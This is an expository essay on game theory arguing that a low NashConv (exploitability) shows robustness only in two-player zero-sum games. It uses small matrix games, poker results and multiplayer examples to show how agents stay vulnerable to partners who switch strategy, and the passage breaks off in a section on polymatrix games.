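# Why low NashConv does not certify robustness or cooperativeness in general-sum games

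## What NashConv measures and what is claimed for it

Researchers in game theory and multi-agent machine learning use NashConv to measure how close a group of decision-makers is to a Nash equilibrium, a state of play in which nobody can do better by changing strategy alone. It adds up what each player could gain by such a change, so zero means an exact equilibrium. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, a low value also means that no opponent can exploit either player by much, which is why many people call it "exploitability". In negotiations, traffic and most joint work, the parties' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. NashConv is still well defined in these settings, and researchers report it, but a low value no longer guarantees that a player will do well against unknown opponents. NashConv also doesn't measure cooperation in any type of game.

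### Players, policies and deviation gains

In game theory, a game has players, a set of options for each player, and a rule that gives every player a payoff for each combination of choices. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome, and each player tries to maximize its own average payoff. A policy, or strategy, is a player's complete plan for every situation it might face, and it may involve randomness. In a game where each player chooses once between two actions, a policy is the probability of choosing the first one. A profile consists of one policy for each player. A player's partners are all the other players, whether friendly or hostile.

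*OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a software library of games and learning algorithms of the same name, classifies games by how the players' payoffs are related. In a constant-sum game, the players' payoffs add up to the same total in every outcome, and in a zero-sum game that total is zero. In an identical-interest game, all players receive the same payoff as each other in each outcome. A general-sum game has no restriction on the total.

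Now fix what the partners do. A best response is a policy that earns a player the most against those fixed policies; there may be several that tie. The player's deviation gain is what it would add to its payoff by switching to a best response while everyone else stays put. Writing $\pi$ for the profile, $\pi_i$ for player $i$'s policy, $\pi_{-i}$ for everyone else's and $u_i$ for player $i$'s expected payoff, the deviation gain is

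$$\delta_i(\pi) = \max_{\pi_i'} u_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}),$$

and NashConv is the sum over all players:

$$\text{NashConv}(\pi) = \sum_i \delta_i(\pi).$$

A deviation gain can't be negative, since keeping the current policy is always an option. The sum is therefore zero only when every deviation gain is zero, that is, when the profile is a Nash equilibrium. Every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one such equilibrium if players may randomise.

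Two other quantities describe a single policy or a single player, with no profile in the background. The guaranteed payoff of a policy is the least it earns over everything the partners might play. The security value of a player is the highest guaranteed payoff that any of its policies achieves:

$$g_i(\pi_i) = \min_{\pi_{-i}} u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}), \qquad s_i = \max_{\pi_i} g_i(\pi_i).$$

### Three small games

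Two-by-two games can illustrate most of the problems with NashConv. In each cell below, the first number is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the Stag Hunt two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone.

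| Stag Hunt | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In Chicken two drivers head for each other. Each would like the other to swerve, and a crash is the worst outcome for both.

| Chicken | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Straight** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma where both players defect, each earns 1. A player who switches to cooperation alone drops to 0, so neither can gain by deviating and NashConv is 0. If both cooperate, each earns 3 but could have earned 4 by defecting alone, so each has a deviation gain of 1 and NashConv is 2. For randomised policies, defecting yields 1 more than cooperating whatever the partner does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so a player's deviation gain equals its probability of cooperating. NashConv is therefore the sum of the two cooperation probabilities.

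The same arithmetic for every profile without randomness gives:

| Game | Profile | Deviation gains | NashConv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | both cooperate | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| | one cooperates, one defects | 1 for the cooperator, 0 for the defector | 1 |
| | both defect | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Stag Hunt | both hunt stag | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| | one hunts stag, one hare | 3 for the stag hunter, 1 for the hare hunter | 4 |
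| | both hunt hare | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Chicken | both swerve | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| | one swerves, one goes straight | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| | both go straight | 1 and 1 | 2 |

The Stag Hunt and Chicken each have one more equilibrium, in which both players randomise. In the Stag Hunt, each player hunts stag with probability 3/4, and in Chicken, each swerves with probability 1/2. NashConv is also zero at these equilibria.

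An action's guaranteed payoff is the lowest entry in its row. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting guarantees 1 and cooperating guarantees 0. In the Stag Hunt, hunting hare guarantees 3 and hunting stag guarantees 0. In Chicken, swerving guarantees 1 and going straight guarantees 0. Randomising doesn't raise the best guarantee in any of the three games, so their security values are 1, 3 and 1.

### How one number came to have two names

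The usual source for the name NashConv is Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm builds up a set of policies by repeatedly training a new approximate best response to a mixture of the old ones. They used the sum of deviation gains to measure how far its output was from equilibrium in Leduc poker, a simplified poker game with six cards and two rounds of betting. They described this measure as already common in poker research and wrote that it can be read as a distance from a Nash equilibrium. They added that it is called exploitability in the two-player setting.

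That parenthesis was a little imprecise from the start, because it omits the condition that the two players' interests be opposed. Leduc poker meets the condition, so the omission caused no error, but the caption over the curves for two-player and three-player poker already begins with the word "Exploitability".

Two years later the *OpenSpiel* paper, with Marc Lanctot again as first author, distinguished NashConv from exploitability more carefully. NashConv applies to any game. Exploitability is NashConv divided by the number of players, and Lanctot and colleagues associate it with two-player constant-sum games. In those games, it can be calculated by adding up what each player would earn with a best response to the other's current policy, subtracting the constant total, and halving the result. The current payoffs don't need to be computed separately because they always add up to that total.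 In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, they add up to 6, 4 or 2 depending on the outcome, so there is no constant to subtract. OpenSpiel's documentation uses the Prisoner's Dilemma as its example of a general-sum game, and the function that returns a game's constant total returns no value for it.

Some recent work keeps to the narrow sense. *Watermarked Game Solving via Perturbed Regret Minimization* (2026) introduces exploitability for two-player zero-sum games, and *NashPG* (2025) computes it for two small poker games with OpenSpiel's routine. Many other papers use the term more broadly. In *ApproxED*, Martin and Sandholm (2025) write of "exploitability, also known as NashConv" and define it for games with any number of players and any payoffs. They also connect it to the older Nikaido–Isoda function, which sums the players' gains from a given set of unilateral switches. NashConv is that function's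 value at the best switches. In *Nash without Numbers*, Gemp, Lanctot and colleagues (2026) use "exploitability" for the largest deviation gain of any player, with no restriction on payoffs, although Lanctot had drawn the distinction in 2019. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) does the same for contests in which each side has its own payoff matrix. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines exploitability as the average deviation gain over $n$ players.

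In *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2026) applies the term "exploitability" to three-player poker but, unusually, notes in a footnote that people have traditionally defined it only for two-player zero-sum games. The paper also suggests why the wider use was convenient. Equilibria are easy to compute in two-player zero-sum games but, as far as anyone knows, hard to compute in general. Standard algorithms are not guaranteed to reach one in games with three or more players, so researchers working on these games need to track how far they still are from equilibrium, and the deviation gains were already available as a measure.

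For present purposes, the choice between the sum, the average and the maximum hardly matters. All three are zero at exactly the same profiles, the average is NashConv divided by $n$, and the largest gain lies between the average and the sum. The choice can matter for optimisation, however. In a five-card, three-player poker game, Ganzfried got the largest gain down to 0.0016 by minimising the sum, against 0.0236 by minimising the largest gain directly, because the sum is the smoother function. Readers who compare figures across papers also have to check which measure each paper reports.

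### The inference

What matters more is what the word "exploitability" suggests. Something with low exploitability ought to be hard to exploit, and an agent that is hard to exploit sounds like an agent one can safely put to work among others. Written out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. NashConv is low, so the profile is near a Nash equilibrium.
2. An agent whose policy belongs to such a profile is playing well.
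3. An agent that plays well is safe with other partners too.
4. An agent that is safe with all sorts of partners is a good cooperator.

The first step is sound if "low" and "near" are read carefully. Multiplying every payoff by a hundred also multiplies NashConv by a hundred, so a value means little without the range of payoffs; the cybersecurity paper rescales its figures for this reason. In large games, researchers cannot compute exact best responses, so they train approximate ones. If the search misses the best deviation, the estimate of a player's gain is too low. "Near" means that players have little to gain by deviating, though their behaviour may be far from any equilibrium. Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma a lone defector got 3.01 instead of 4 and a lone cooperator got 0.99 instead of 0. Mutual cooperation would then have a NashConv of 0.02, but the only equilibrium would still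 be mutual defection, where both players choose the opposite action.

The second step holds only in the limited sense that the agent is doing about as well as it can against the partners in the profile. For example, an agent whose partner hunts hare can do no better than to hunt hare too.

The third step of the argument fails because NashConv scores a profile, while robustness is one agent's ability to keep its payoff when partners differ from those it assumed or trained with. A deviation gain measures how much an agent could improve its payoff by changing its policy while its partners' policies stay fixed. Testing robustness requires varying the partners' policies while the agent's stays fixed. In the Stag Hunt, when both players hunt stag, the row player gets 4 and would get 3 by switching to hare, so it has no reason to switch. NashConv includes this comparison, which runs down a column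 of the payoff table. It omits the comparison along the row, where the row player's payoff from hunting stag falls from 4 to 0 if its partner switches to hare.

A single policy has no NashConv of its own, because the score depends on every player's policy. "Hunt stag" belongs to one profile that scores 0 and another that scores 4. In Chicken, a profile in which one player goes straight scores 0 if the other swerves and 2 if the other also goes straight.

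The difference matters because agents often meet partners they didn't train with. Agents are commonly trained by self-play, in which a learner practises against copies of itself. MacQueen (2023) points out in *Guarantees for Self-Play via Polymatrix Decomposability* that the agents it meets afterwards may behave very differently from what the practice led it to expect. Lanctot and colleagues evidently didn't regard NashConv as an answer to this in 2017. In the same paper, they warned that best responses to computed equilibria overfit to one particular equilibrium in general-sum games, and they introduced a separate measurement for unfamiliar partners. They trained several pairs of agents under identical conditions, then swapped partners between the pairs. In a simple game of laser tag, the agents lost 34.2% of their reward after the swap. They were independent learners and nobody had shown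 them to be at equilibrium, so the result by itself is no counterexample to step 3. But a deviation gain can't measure this loss, because the loss appears only after the partners change.

Step 4 would fail even if step 3 were valid. Cooperativeness is also a property of an agent, namely its disposition to reach and sustain outcomes that are better for all players where these exist. Mutual defection has a NashConv of zero, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

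Two-player zero-sum games are the one setting where a measure of the profile can also safely be read as a measure of the agents in it. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) average the deviation gains over the players, describe the result as the payoff deficit of "a policy" against an optimal adversary, and take lower values as a sign of greater worst-case robustness. They do this only for Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and Liar's dice, where that reading is standard, and use other methods to rank agents across their much wider collection of games. For two-player zero-sum games, Ganzfried's footnote defines a single agent's exploitability as the value of the game, meaning the payoff a player can secure with best play, minus what the agent's policy earns against its worst opponent. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses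 the same definition for zero-sum games that unfold over many steps, and adds the two players' shortfalls to get the duality gap, which equals NashConv in these games.

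## Why a low value guarantees robustness in two-player zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, player 1 earns $u(x, y)$ and player 2 earns $-u(x, y)$, where $x$ and $y$ are their policies. The most player 2 could gain by switching policies is therefore also the most player 1 could lose from that switch. So a sum of deviation gains also limits the damage an opponent can do, even though it measures only each player's own incentive to deviate.

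### From deviation gains to a guaranteed payoff

Player 1's deviation gain is $\max_{x'} u(x', y) - u(x, y)$. Player 2 wants $u$ to be as small as possible, so its deviation gain is $u(x, y) - \min_{y'} u(x, y')$. In the sum, the current payoff $u(x, y)$ cancels:

$$\text{NashConv}(x, y) = \max_{x'} u(x', y) - \min_{y'} u(x, y').$$

The minimum is $g_1(x)$, the guaranteed payoff of $x$. The maximum is what player 1 could earn against $y$ with a best response. Let $v$ be player 1's security value, which in these games also goes by the name "value of the game". Some policy secures at least $v$ against every opponent, including $y$, so the maximum can't be below $v$. Rearranging gives

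$$g_1(x) = \max_{x'} u(x', y) - \text{NashConv}(x, y) \geq v - \text{NashConv}(x, y).$$

The same steps for player 2 give $g_2(y) \geq -v - \text{NashConv}(x, y)$. The guarantee for $x$ holds against every opponent, not just $y$, including one who knows $x$ in advance.

In Rock-Paper-Scissors, a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss -1, and the value of the game is 0. Suppose $x$ plays rock with probability 0.4 and paper and scissors with probability 0.3 each, while $y$ plays all three equally often.

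| Opponent plays | Chance that $x$ wins | Chance that $x$ loses | Payoff of $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Paper | 0.3 | 0.4 | -0.1 |
| Scissors | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Against the uniform $y$, every policy earns 0, so player 1 cannot gain by switching. Player 2 could gain 0.1 by switching to paper, so NashConv is 0.1. The guaranteed payoff of $x$ is -0.1, so the bound is tight.

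If both players use $x$, each could gain 0.1 by switching to paper, and NashConv rises to 0.2. The guaranteed payoff of $x$ is still -0.1, but the bound falls to -0.2 because half of NashConv now comes from the other player's mistakes. If one agent plays both seats equally often, its worst average payoff is $(g_1(x) + g_2(y))/2$, which equals $-\text{NashConv}/2$ exactly. This calculation doesn't require knowing the value $v$, because $v$ cancels.

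### What the guarantee rests on

The bound requires only that the players' payoffs be opposed. If they are not, the switch that is best for the partner may differ from the one that is worst for the agent, so the agent can lose heavily when the partner changes strategy, even if the partner can gain nothing by doing so.

Three further facts explain why researchers can treat an equilibrium policy in these games as simply a good policy. They all follow from the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928:

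$$\max_x \min_y u(x, y) = \min_y \max_x u(x, y).$$

On the left side, player 1 fixes a policy and player 2 responds, while on the right side the order is reversed. The order makes no difference when players may randomise. A Rock-Paper-Scissors player who announces "rock" will lose, but one who announces an even mixture gives the opponent no advantage, provided the individual draws stay secret. If players could not randomise in this game, the left side would be -1, the right side would be 1, and NashConv would be 2 at every profile. The theorem guarantees that NashConv can reach zero. It also rules out any benefit from commitment, whereas a driver in Chicken who visibly commits to going straight can force the other to swerve.

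All equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game also have the same value. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) gives a short proof that equilibrium policies are exactly the ones with the best guarantee. At an equilibrium, player 2 already minimizes the payoff of player 1's policy $x$, so player 1's current payoff is the payoff that $x$ guarantees. If some other policy guaranteed more, player 1 would gain by switching to it, and the profile wouldn't be an equilibrium. Each player therefore gets its security value at every equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt, by contrast, both hunters get 4 at one equilibrium and 3 at another.

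Equilibrium policies can also be recombined. Suppose $(x, y)$ and $(x', y')$ are both equilibria. Then $x$ guarantees player 1 at least $v$, and $y'$ holds player 1 to at most $v$. When they meet, player 1 gets exactly $v$ and neither side can improve, so $(x, y')$ is an equilibrium too. The approximate version follows from writing NashConv as two shortfalls:

$$\text{NashConv}(x, y) = [v - g_1(x)] + [-v - g_2(y)].$$

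Each bracket depends on one policy and is never negative, so if one pair of agents has a NashConv of 0.1 and another has 0.2, swapping partners can't produce a pair with a NashConv above 0.3. General-sum games have no such limit, and equilibrium policies from different pairs can perform badly when paired.

### Why poker made it a standard

A learner in a single-agent problem can maximise its average reward, but in a game that average depends on the opponents, whose distribution may be unknown. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) explains that the usual solution is to aim for a worst-case guarantee and measure progress by exploitability. An agent with zero exploitability can't lose on average to any opponent if it plays each seat half the time.

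Poker suited this approach well. In a two-player game, one player wins what the other loses, and hidden cards make randomising necessary. Tournament results are hard to interpret because luck has a large effect and because A can beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. The obstacle was computing the best response. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh et al., 2011) puts the number of states in two-player limit Texas hold'em at $9.17 \times 10^{17}$. At three billion states per second, visiting them all would have taken ten years.

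They solved this problem without approximating. Their program went through the game's public events and, at each point, evaluated together all the private hands a player might hold, since the opponent couldn't tell them apart. It sorted hands by strength to avoid comparing every pair, treated hands as identical if they differed only by an irrelevant swap of suits, and divided the work into 24,570 independent pieces. With 72 processors, a full calculation took just over a day.

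The results are in thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per game, averaged over both seats:

| Agent | Loss to a best response |
|---|---|
| Always raise | 3,698 |
| Always call | 1,163 |
| Always fold | 750 |
| Seven agents from the 2010 computer poker competition | 135 to 422 |

For comparison, strong human professionals aim to win about 50. Every competition agent in the table could therefore lose far more than that, though Johanson and colleagues thought it unlikely that an opponent could inflict such losses without knowing the agent's complete strategy beforehand. Nobody could have inferred these figures from the tournament results. The top-ranked agent, Rockhopper, had an exploitability of 300, yet it narrowly beat the least exploitable agent, which had an exploitability of 135. PULPO, with an exploitability of 399, won the event that rewarded the largest total winnings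 because it gave up some safety to win more from weak players.

Limit hold'em was too large to solve directly, so programmers solved a smaller version that grouped similar hands, then played the resulting policy in the real game. As the solver ran longer, the policy's exploitability kept falling in the smaller game, but in the real game it fell quickly at first and then slowly rose. The guarantee applies only to the game used to compute the deviation gains, and a policy can overfit to a simplified model even when the game is zero-sum.

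Exploitability is still useful for comparing algorithms. Rudolph and colleagues wrote code to calculate it exactly for five games with millions of distinct decision situations, and used it to score 7,000 training runs. Learning methods built on specialised game-solving algorithms did not outperform simpler, general-purpose ones. Earlier work had often relied on tiny games or head-to-head matches, which made such a comparison difficult.

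### What zero leaves open even here

The guarantee only sets a minimum payoff. For example, the uniform policy in Rock-Paper-Scissors earns 0 against an opponent who always plays rock, although paper would earn 1 every time. Schmid gives an example with high exploitability, in which a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because a perfect opponent beats both.

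Policies with the same worst-case payoff can also behave differently. *Which Nash Equilibrium?* (Leal, 2026) studied zero-sum games with infinitely many equilibria and found that the choice of algorithm determined which one a solver reached. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, R-NaD (the learning method behind the game-playing agent DeepNash) reached a policy that bluffs 18% of the time, while CFR+, a standard poker algorithm, reached one that bluffs about 7% of the time.

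That difference gains nothing against a perfect opponent. Against opponents who folded or called too often, the R-NaD policy did at least as well as the CFR+ policy in all 25 cases that Leal tested. The largest difference was 0.018 per game, in a game whose value is -1/18, or about -0.056. In two of the simpler matrix games, the CFR+ policy was ahead in 17 of 25 cases. These effects are small and come from one person's experiments on very small games. Leal also counted a solver as converged once its NashConv fell below 0.02, which is about as large as the biggest difference, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. But regardless of that size, even when interests are perfectly opposed, a NashConv of zero determines an agent's worst-case result but not how well it does against weaker opponents.

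### Wider classes of two-player games

The payoffs needn't add up to zero for the guarantee to hold. A game is strictly competitive if, whenever the players move from one profile to another, either both expected payoffs stay the same or one rises and the other falls. Robert Aumann asserted that these games are zero-sum games in disguise, and *Rank Reduction in Bimatrix Games* (2019) notes that other theorists cited his claim in their own arguments. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, found no published proof and supplied two. They showed that the payoffs must satisfy

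$$u_2 = -\lambda u_1 + \mu$$

for some positive $\lambda$ and some constant $\mu$.

One of their proofs rescales player 1's payoffs and player 2's losses so that both run from 0 to 1. Player 1's best outcome must be player 2's worst, and vice versa, so the two tables agree at those extremes. If they disagree elsewhere, some cell has the largest disagreement. The players can randomise between the extremes so that player 1's expected payoff equals the payoff in that cell. Player 2's expected loss must then match the cell too, because the game is strictly competitive, so the average disagreement under this randomised profile must equal the largest one. That is impossible, because the profile puts some weight on an extreme cell, where the disagreement is zero. *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser, 2024) extended the result to games with infinitely many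 actions, as long as players can mix policies and expected payoffs are linear in the mixture.

So everything survives in strictly competitive games except the scale of the number. Player 2's deviation gain $\delta_2$ is now $\lambda$ times what player 1 stands to lose, and the bound becomes

$$g_1(x) \geq s_1 - \delta_1 - \delta_2/\lambda.$$

Suppose player 2's payoffs in the Rock-Paper-Scissors example are divided by 100. NashConv drops from 0.1 to 0.001, but $x$ can still lose 0.1, so treating the raw sum as a guarantee understates the possible loss by a factor of 100.

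The condition must also cover randomised profiles. Below, the players rank the four outcomes in exactly opposite order, yet the game isn't strictly competitive.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 0 | 0, 6 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 5 | 2, 1 |

At the only equilibrium, the row player chooses Top with probability 0.4, the column player chooses Left with probability 0.5, and the row player earns 1.5. If the column player instead always chooses Right, its own payoff stays at 3, but the row player's falls to 1.2. The row player could have guaranteed itself 1.5 by choosing Top with probability 0.25. So its equilibrium policy does not give the best guarantee, even though NashConv is zero.

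Moulin and Vial (1978), in *Strategically zero-sum games*, defined a larger class and characterised it as the games in which correlating the players' random choices cannot improve on an equilibrium where both players use all their actions. *A Manifold of Polynomial Time Solvable Bimatrix Games* (2019) relates this class to strategic equivalence, under which two games are equivalent if they have exactly the same equilibria. One can build a strategically zero-sum game from a zero-sum game by multiplying each player's payoffs by a positive number and adding a bonus that depends only on the partner's action. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016) calls this bonus "non-strategic" because no player can affect their own.

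If each player in a zero-sum game also receives a bonus that depends only on the other player's actions, the bonuses cancel out of every deviation gain. The equilibria are therefore the same as in the original game, and policies from different equilibria can still be combined to form an equilibrium. But an equilibrium policy no longer guarantees its equilibrium payoff, because the other player can take the bonus away. For example, if player 1 in Rock-Paper-Scissors gets an extra 1 whenever player 2 plays rock, uniform play by both is still an equilibrium, and player 1 earns 1/3 on average. If player 2 switches to playing only paper, player 1 earns 0, although it could have guaranteed itself an average of 1/3 by playing rock a third of the time and scissors otherwise. In games of this kind, payoffs can also differ between equilibria, because the other player's policy, and therefore the bonus,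 can differ.

The Prisoner's Dilemma belongs to this class. Its payoff table, given earlier, is the sum of two parts. The first is a zero-sum game in which a lone defector takes 1 from the cooperator and matching choices pay 0. The second is a bonus to each player of 3 if its partner cooperates and 1 if its partner defects. Cooperation is worthwhile only because of these bonuses, which do not affect NashConv.

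### Why three-player zero-sum games don't qualify

With three players, payoffs that sum to zero don't guarantee that every two players have opposed interests. Schmid points out that adding a dummy player, who has no choices and absorbs the difference, turns any general-sum game into a zero-sum game. In the Stag Hunt, the dummy would receive -8 when both hunt stag, -6 when both hunt hare and -3 otherwise. The hunters' payoffs and deviation gains stay the same, and the dummy can't deviate, so NashConv doesn't change either. A hunter who goes for the stag can still fall from 4 to 0 if the other switches to hare. In the OpenSpiel paper, Lanctot and colleagues describe constant-sum games as "strictly competitive" whatever the number of players, but the two hunters have a common interest in the stag.

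The guarantee can also fail without a dummy. Suppose three players each choose A or B. If all three make the same choice, nobody pays. Otherwise, the player in the minority pays 1 to each of the other two. When all three choose A, anyone who switches alone loses 2, so NashConv is zero. But if two players switch to B together, each gains 1 and the third loses 2. The third player could have limited their average loss to 1 by choosing A and B with equal probability. NashConv doesn't capture this risk because it counts only what each player can gain by switching alone.

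In games with more than two players, a player can still look for the policy with the best guarantee by treating all the others as one opponent, but an equilibrium policy need not be that policy. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*, by Cai, Candogan and colleagues, shows that this is true even in zero-sum games where each player's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from separate two-player games. The paper also shows that equilibria in these polymatrix games are easy to compute, but that payoffs may differ between equilibria and that policies taken from different equilibria may not form an equilibrium together.

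## How much an agent loses when others leave the equilibrium

In a general-sum game, an agent can lose more from a partner's policy switch than the partner gains. The agent may lose nearly everything when the switch barely benefits the partner, and it may lose far more than the partner when the switch hurts both.

### Measuring the loss

MacQueen and Wright, in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023), call this loss vulnerability. An agent's vulnerability is its payoff at a profile minus the least it would earn, with the same policy, if its partners switched to other policies in some set $S$:

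$$\text{Vul}_i(\pi, S) = u_i(\pi) - \min_{\pi_{-i}' \in S} u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}').$$

Whoever applies the definition has to choose $S$. It may contain every possible policy, or only those that some training method would produce. If it contains everything, as it does below unless stated otherwise, the second term is the agent's guaranteed payoff $g_i(\pi_i)$. Vulnerability then splits into two parts:

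$$\text{Vul}_i(\pi) = [u_i(\pi) - s_i] + [s_i - g_i(\pi_i)].$$

The first bracket is what the agent earns beyond its security value. No policy can guarantee this excess, so the agent always depends on its partners for it. The second bracket is the loss that a safer policy would have avoided. At a Nash equilibrium neither bracket is negative, because a best response earns at least the security value.

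NashConv leaves out the payoffs that determine how much an agent loses when others deviate. In a two-by-two game where neither player randomises, NashConv depends on only four of the eight payoffs: each player's current payoff and the payoff each would get by switching alone. At mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the lone cooperator's payoff of 0 isn't among the four. Changing it to -1,000 would leave NashConv at 2 but raise each player's loss if the other defects from 3 to 1,003. NashConv alone therefore puts no limit on the loss.

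### Four two-player games

Suppose again that the lone defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma gets 3.01 instead of 4, this time with the other payoffs unchanged. NashConv at mutual cooperation is still only 0.02, but if one player defects to gain the extra 0.01, the other drops from 3 to 0. Defecting would have guaranteed the other player at least 1, avoiding a third of the loss. Moving the lone defector's payoff closer to 3 brings NashConv arbitrarily close to zero, while the loss stays at 3.

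In the Stag Hunt, NashConv is zero whether both players hunt stag or both hunt hare, but the agent's vulnerability differs. When both hunt stag, its vulnerability is 4, because its payoff falls from 4 to 0 if the partner switches to hare. When both hunt hare, its vulnerability is 0, because it gets 3 whatever the partner does.

The partner loses 1 when it abandons the stag, but in the randomised equilibrium of Chicken it loses nothing by making the switch that harms the agent. Each driver swerves with probability 1/2 and earns 1.5 on average. If the partner starts going straight every time, the agent gets 1 when it swerves and 0 when it doesn't, or 0.5 on average. It could have guaranteed itself 1 by always swerving. The partner still earns 1.5 on average, because swerving and going straight are equally good for it against the agent's even mixture. In general, each player's probabilities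 in a randomised equilibrium keep the *other* player indifferent, and they don't necessarily protect the player who uses them.

In these three games, the agent earns more than its security value while the partner cooperates, so one could argue that the higher payoff compensates for the risk. In the next game, the agent takes a risk without earning more than its security value. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler discussed games of this kind in 1972.

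| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 6 | 4, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 6, 0 | 0, 4 |

In the only equilibrium, both players choose each action half the time, and each earns 3 on average. If the column player switches to always choosing Right, it still earns 3, but the row player's average falls to 2. If the row player instead chooses Top with probability 3/4, it earns $\frac{3}{4} \cdot 2 + \frac{1}{4} \cdot 6 = 3$ against Left and $\frac{3}{4} \cdot 4 + \frac{1}{4} \cdot 0 = 3$ against Right. This policy guarantees the row player its equilibrium payoff whatever the column player does, so a cautious row player seems to have little reason to prefer the equilibrium policy.

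The table gives the row player's figures for all four games. The last column shows how much the partner's own payoff changes when the partner makes the switch that is worst for the agent.

| Profile | NashConv | Payoff | Guaranteed payoff | Security value | Vulnerability | Change for the partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma with temptation 3.01, both cooperate | 0.02 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | +0.01 |
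| Stag Hunt, both hunt stag | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 4 | -1 |
| Chicken, both randomise | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Top/Bottom game, both randomise | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

NashConv can even be higher for a more robust profile. In the Top/Bottom game, the column player can also guarantee itself 3, by choosing Left with probability 1/4. If both players use their safest policies, each earns 3, as at the equilibrium, and neither can fall below 3 whatever the other does. But the row player could gain 0.5 by always choosing Top, and the column player could gain 1.5 by always choosing Left. NashConv is therefore 2 at this profile, even though it is safer for both players than the equilibrium, where NashConv is 0.

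### Moves that nobody makes

In a game with several moves, a policy has to specify what to do in situations that may never arise. Suppose the partner moves first and can either stop or continue. If it stops, both players get 5. If it continues, the agent chooses between an outcome where both get 4 and one where the partner gets 4 and the agent gets -100.

If an agent's policy picks the -100, this mistake doesn't affect its payoff as long as the partner stops, so the agent gains nothing by correcting it. The partner gains nothing by continuing, because it would get 4 instead of 5. NashConv is therefore zero, but the agent's vulnerability is 105. If its policy picked the 4, its vulnerability would be 1.

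In a two-player zero-sum game, such a blunder would raise NashConv, because a position where the agent throws away 100 would be worth 100 to the opponent, who could gain by deviating to reach it. In a general-sum game, the partner may have no incentive to go there. Self-play training may not remove the mistake either, because a learner whose practice partners always stop gets no feedback on what to do after they continue.

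One remedy is to add occasional mistakes to the partner's policy. If the partner continues by mistake with probability $\varepsilon$, the agent could gain $104\varepsilon$ by choosing the better outcome, so the flaw appears in its deviation gain. Stricter versions of Nash equilibrium use this idea. In trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, for example, each policy must remain optimal when every player makes small mistakes. These versions exclude the policy that gets -100 when the partner continues. They still allow both players to hunt stag, because stag remains the better choice when the partner rarely errs, so the stag hunter's vulnerability is still 4.

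### Several partners at once

MacQueen and Wright give another example of the harm partners can do by switching together, a three-player game called Offense-Defense. Player 0 either relaxes or defends. Players 1 and 2 each attack either player 0 or the other. An attack on player 0 takes $\beta$ from it if it relaxes and nothing if it defends. If player 1 attacks player 2 while player 2 attacks player 0, player 1 takes $\beta$ from player 2, and the same holds with their roles reversed. If players 1 and 2 attack each other, or both attack player 0, neither takes anything from the other.

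Suppose player 0 relaxes while players 1 and 2 attack each other. Everyone gets 0. If player 1 alone attacks player 0 instead, it takes $\beta$ from player 0 but loses $\beta$ to player 2, so it gains nothing. The same is true of player 2, and player 0 would still get 0 if it defended. NashConv is therefore zero. But if players 1 and 2 both attack player 0, each gains $\beta$ and player 0 loses $2\beta$.

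Player 0 could have avoided this loss by defending. The profile in which player 0 defends is also an equilibrium and also gives everyone a payoff of 0, but no combination of switches by the other two players can lower player 0's payoff. NashConv and the payoffs are the same at both equilibria, even though player 0 risks losing $2\beta$ only at the first.

A safe policy isn't always available. *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies symmetric zero-sum games with more than two players, where each player's fair share is 0. It proves that in some of these games the opponents can choose fixed policies against which no policy averages 0 or more, even if the agent knows those policies and the opponents randomise independently of each other. In such games, an equilibrium that gives everyone 0 necessarily leaves each player vulnerable, and the first bracket in the formula for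 vulnerability is positive whatever policy the agent chooses.

### Games that split into two-player contests

MacQueen and Wright also asked when self-play gives protection in games with many players. Their answer relies on polymatrix games, in which a player's total payoff is the sum of its payoffs from separate two-player contests, and each player must use the same policy in all of its contests. In a constant-sum polymatrix game, the players' payoffs add up to the same total in every outcome, and one can rewrite the game so that each contest is also constant-sum.

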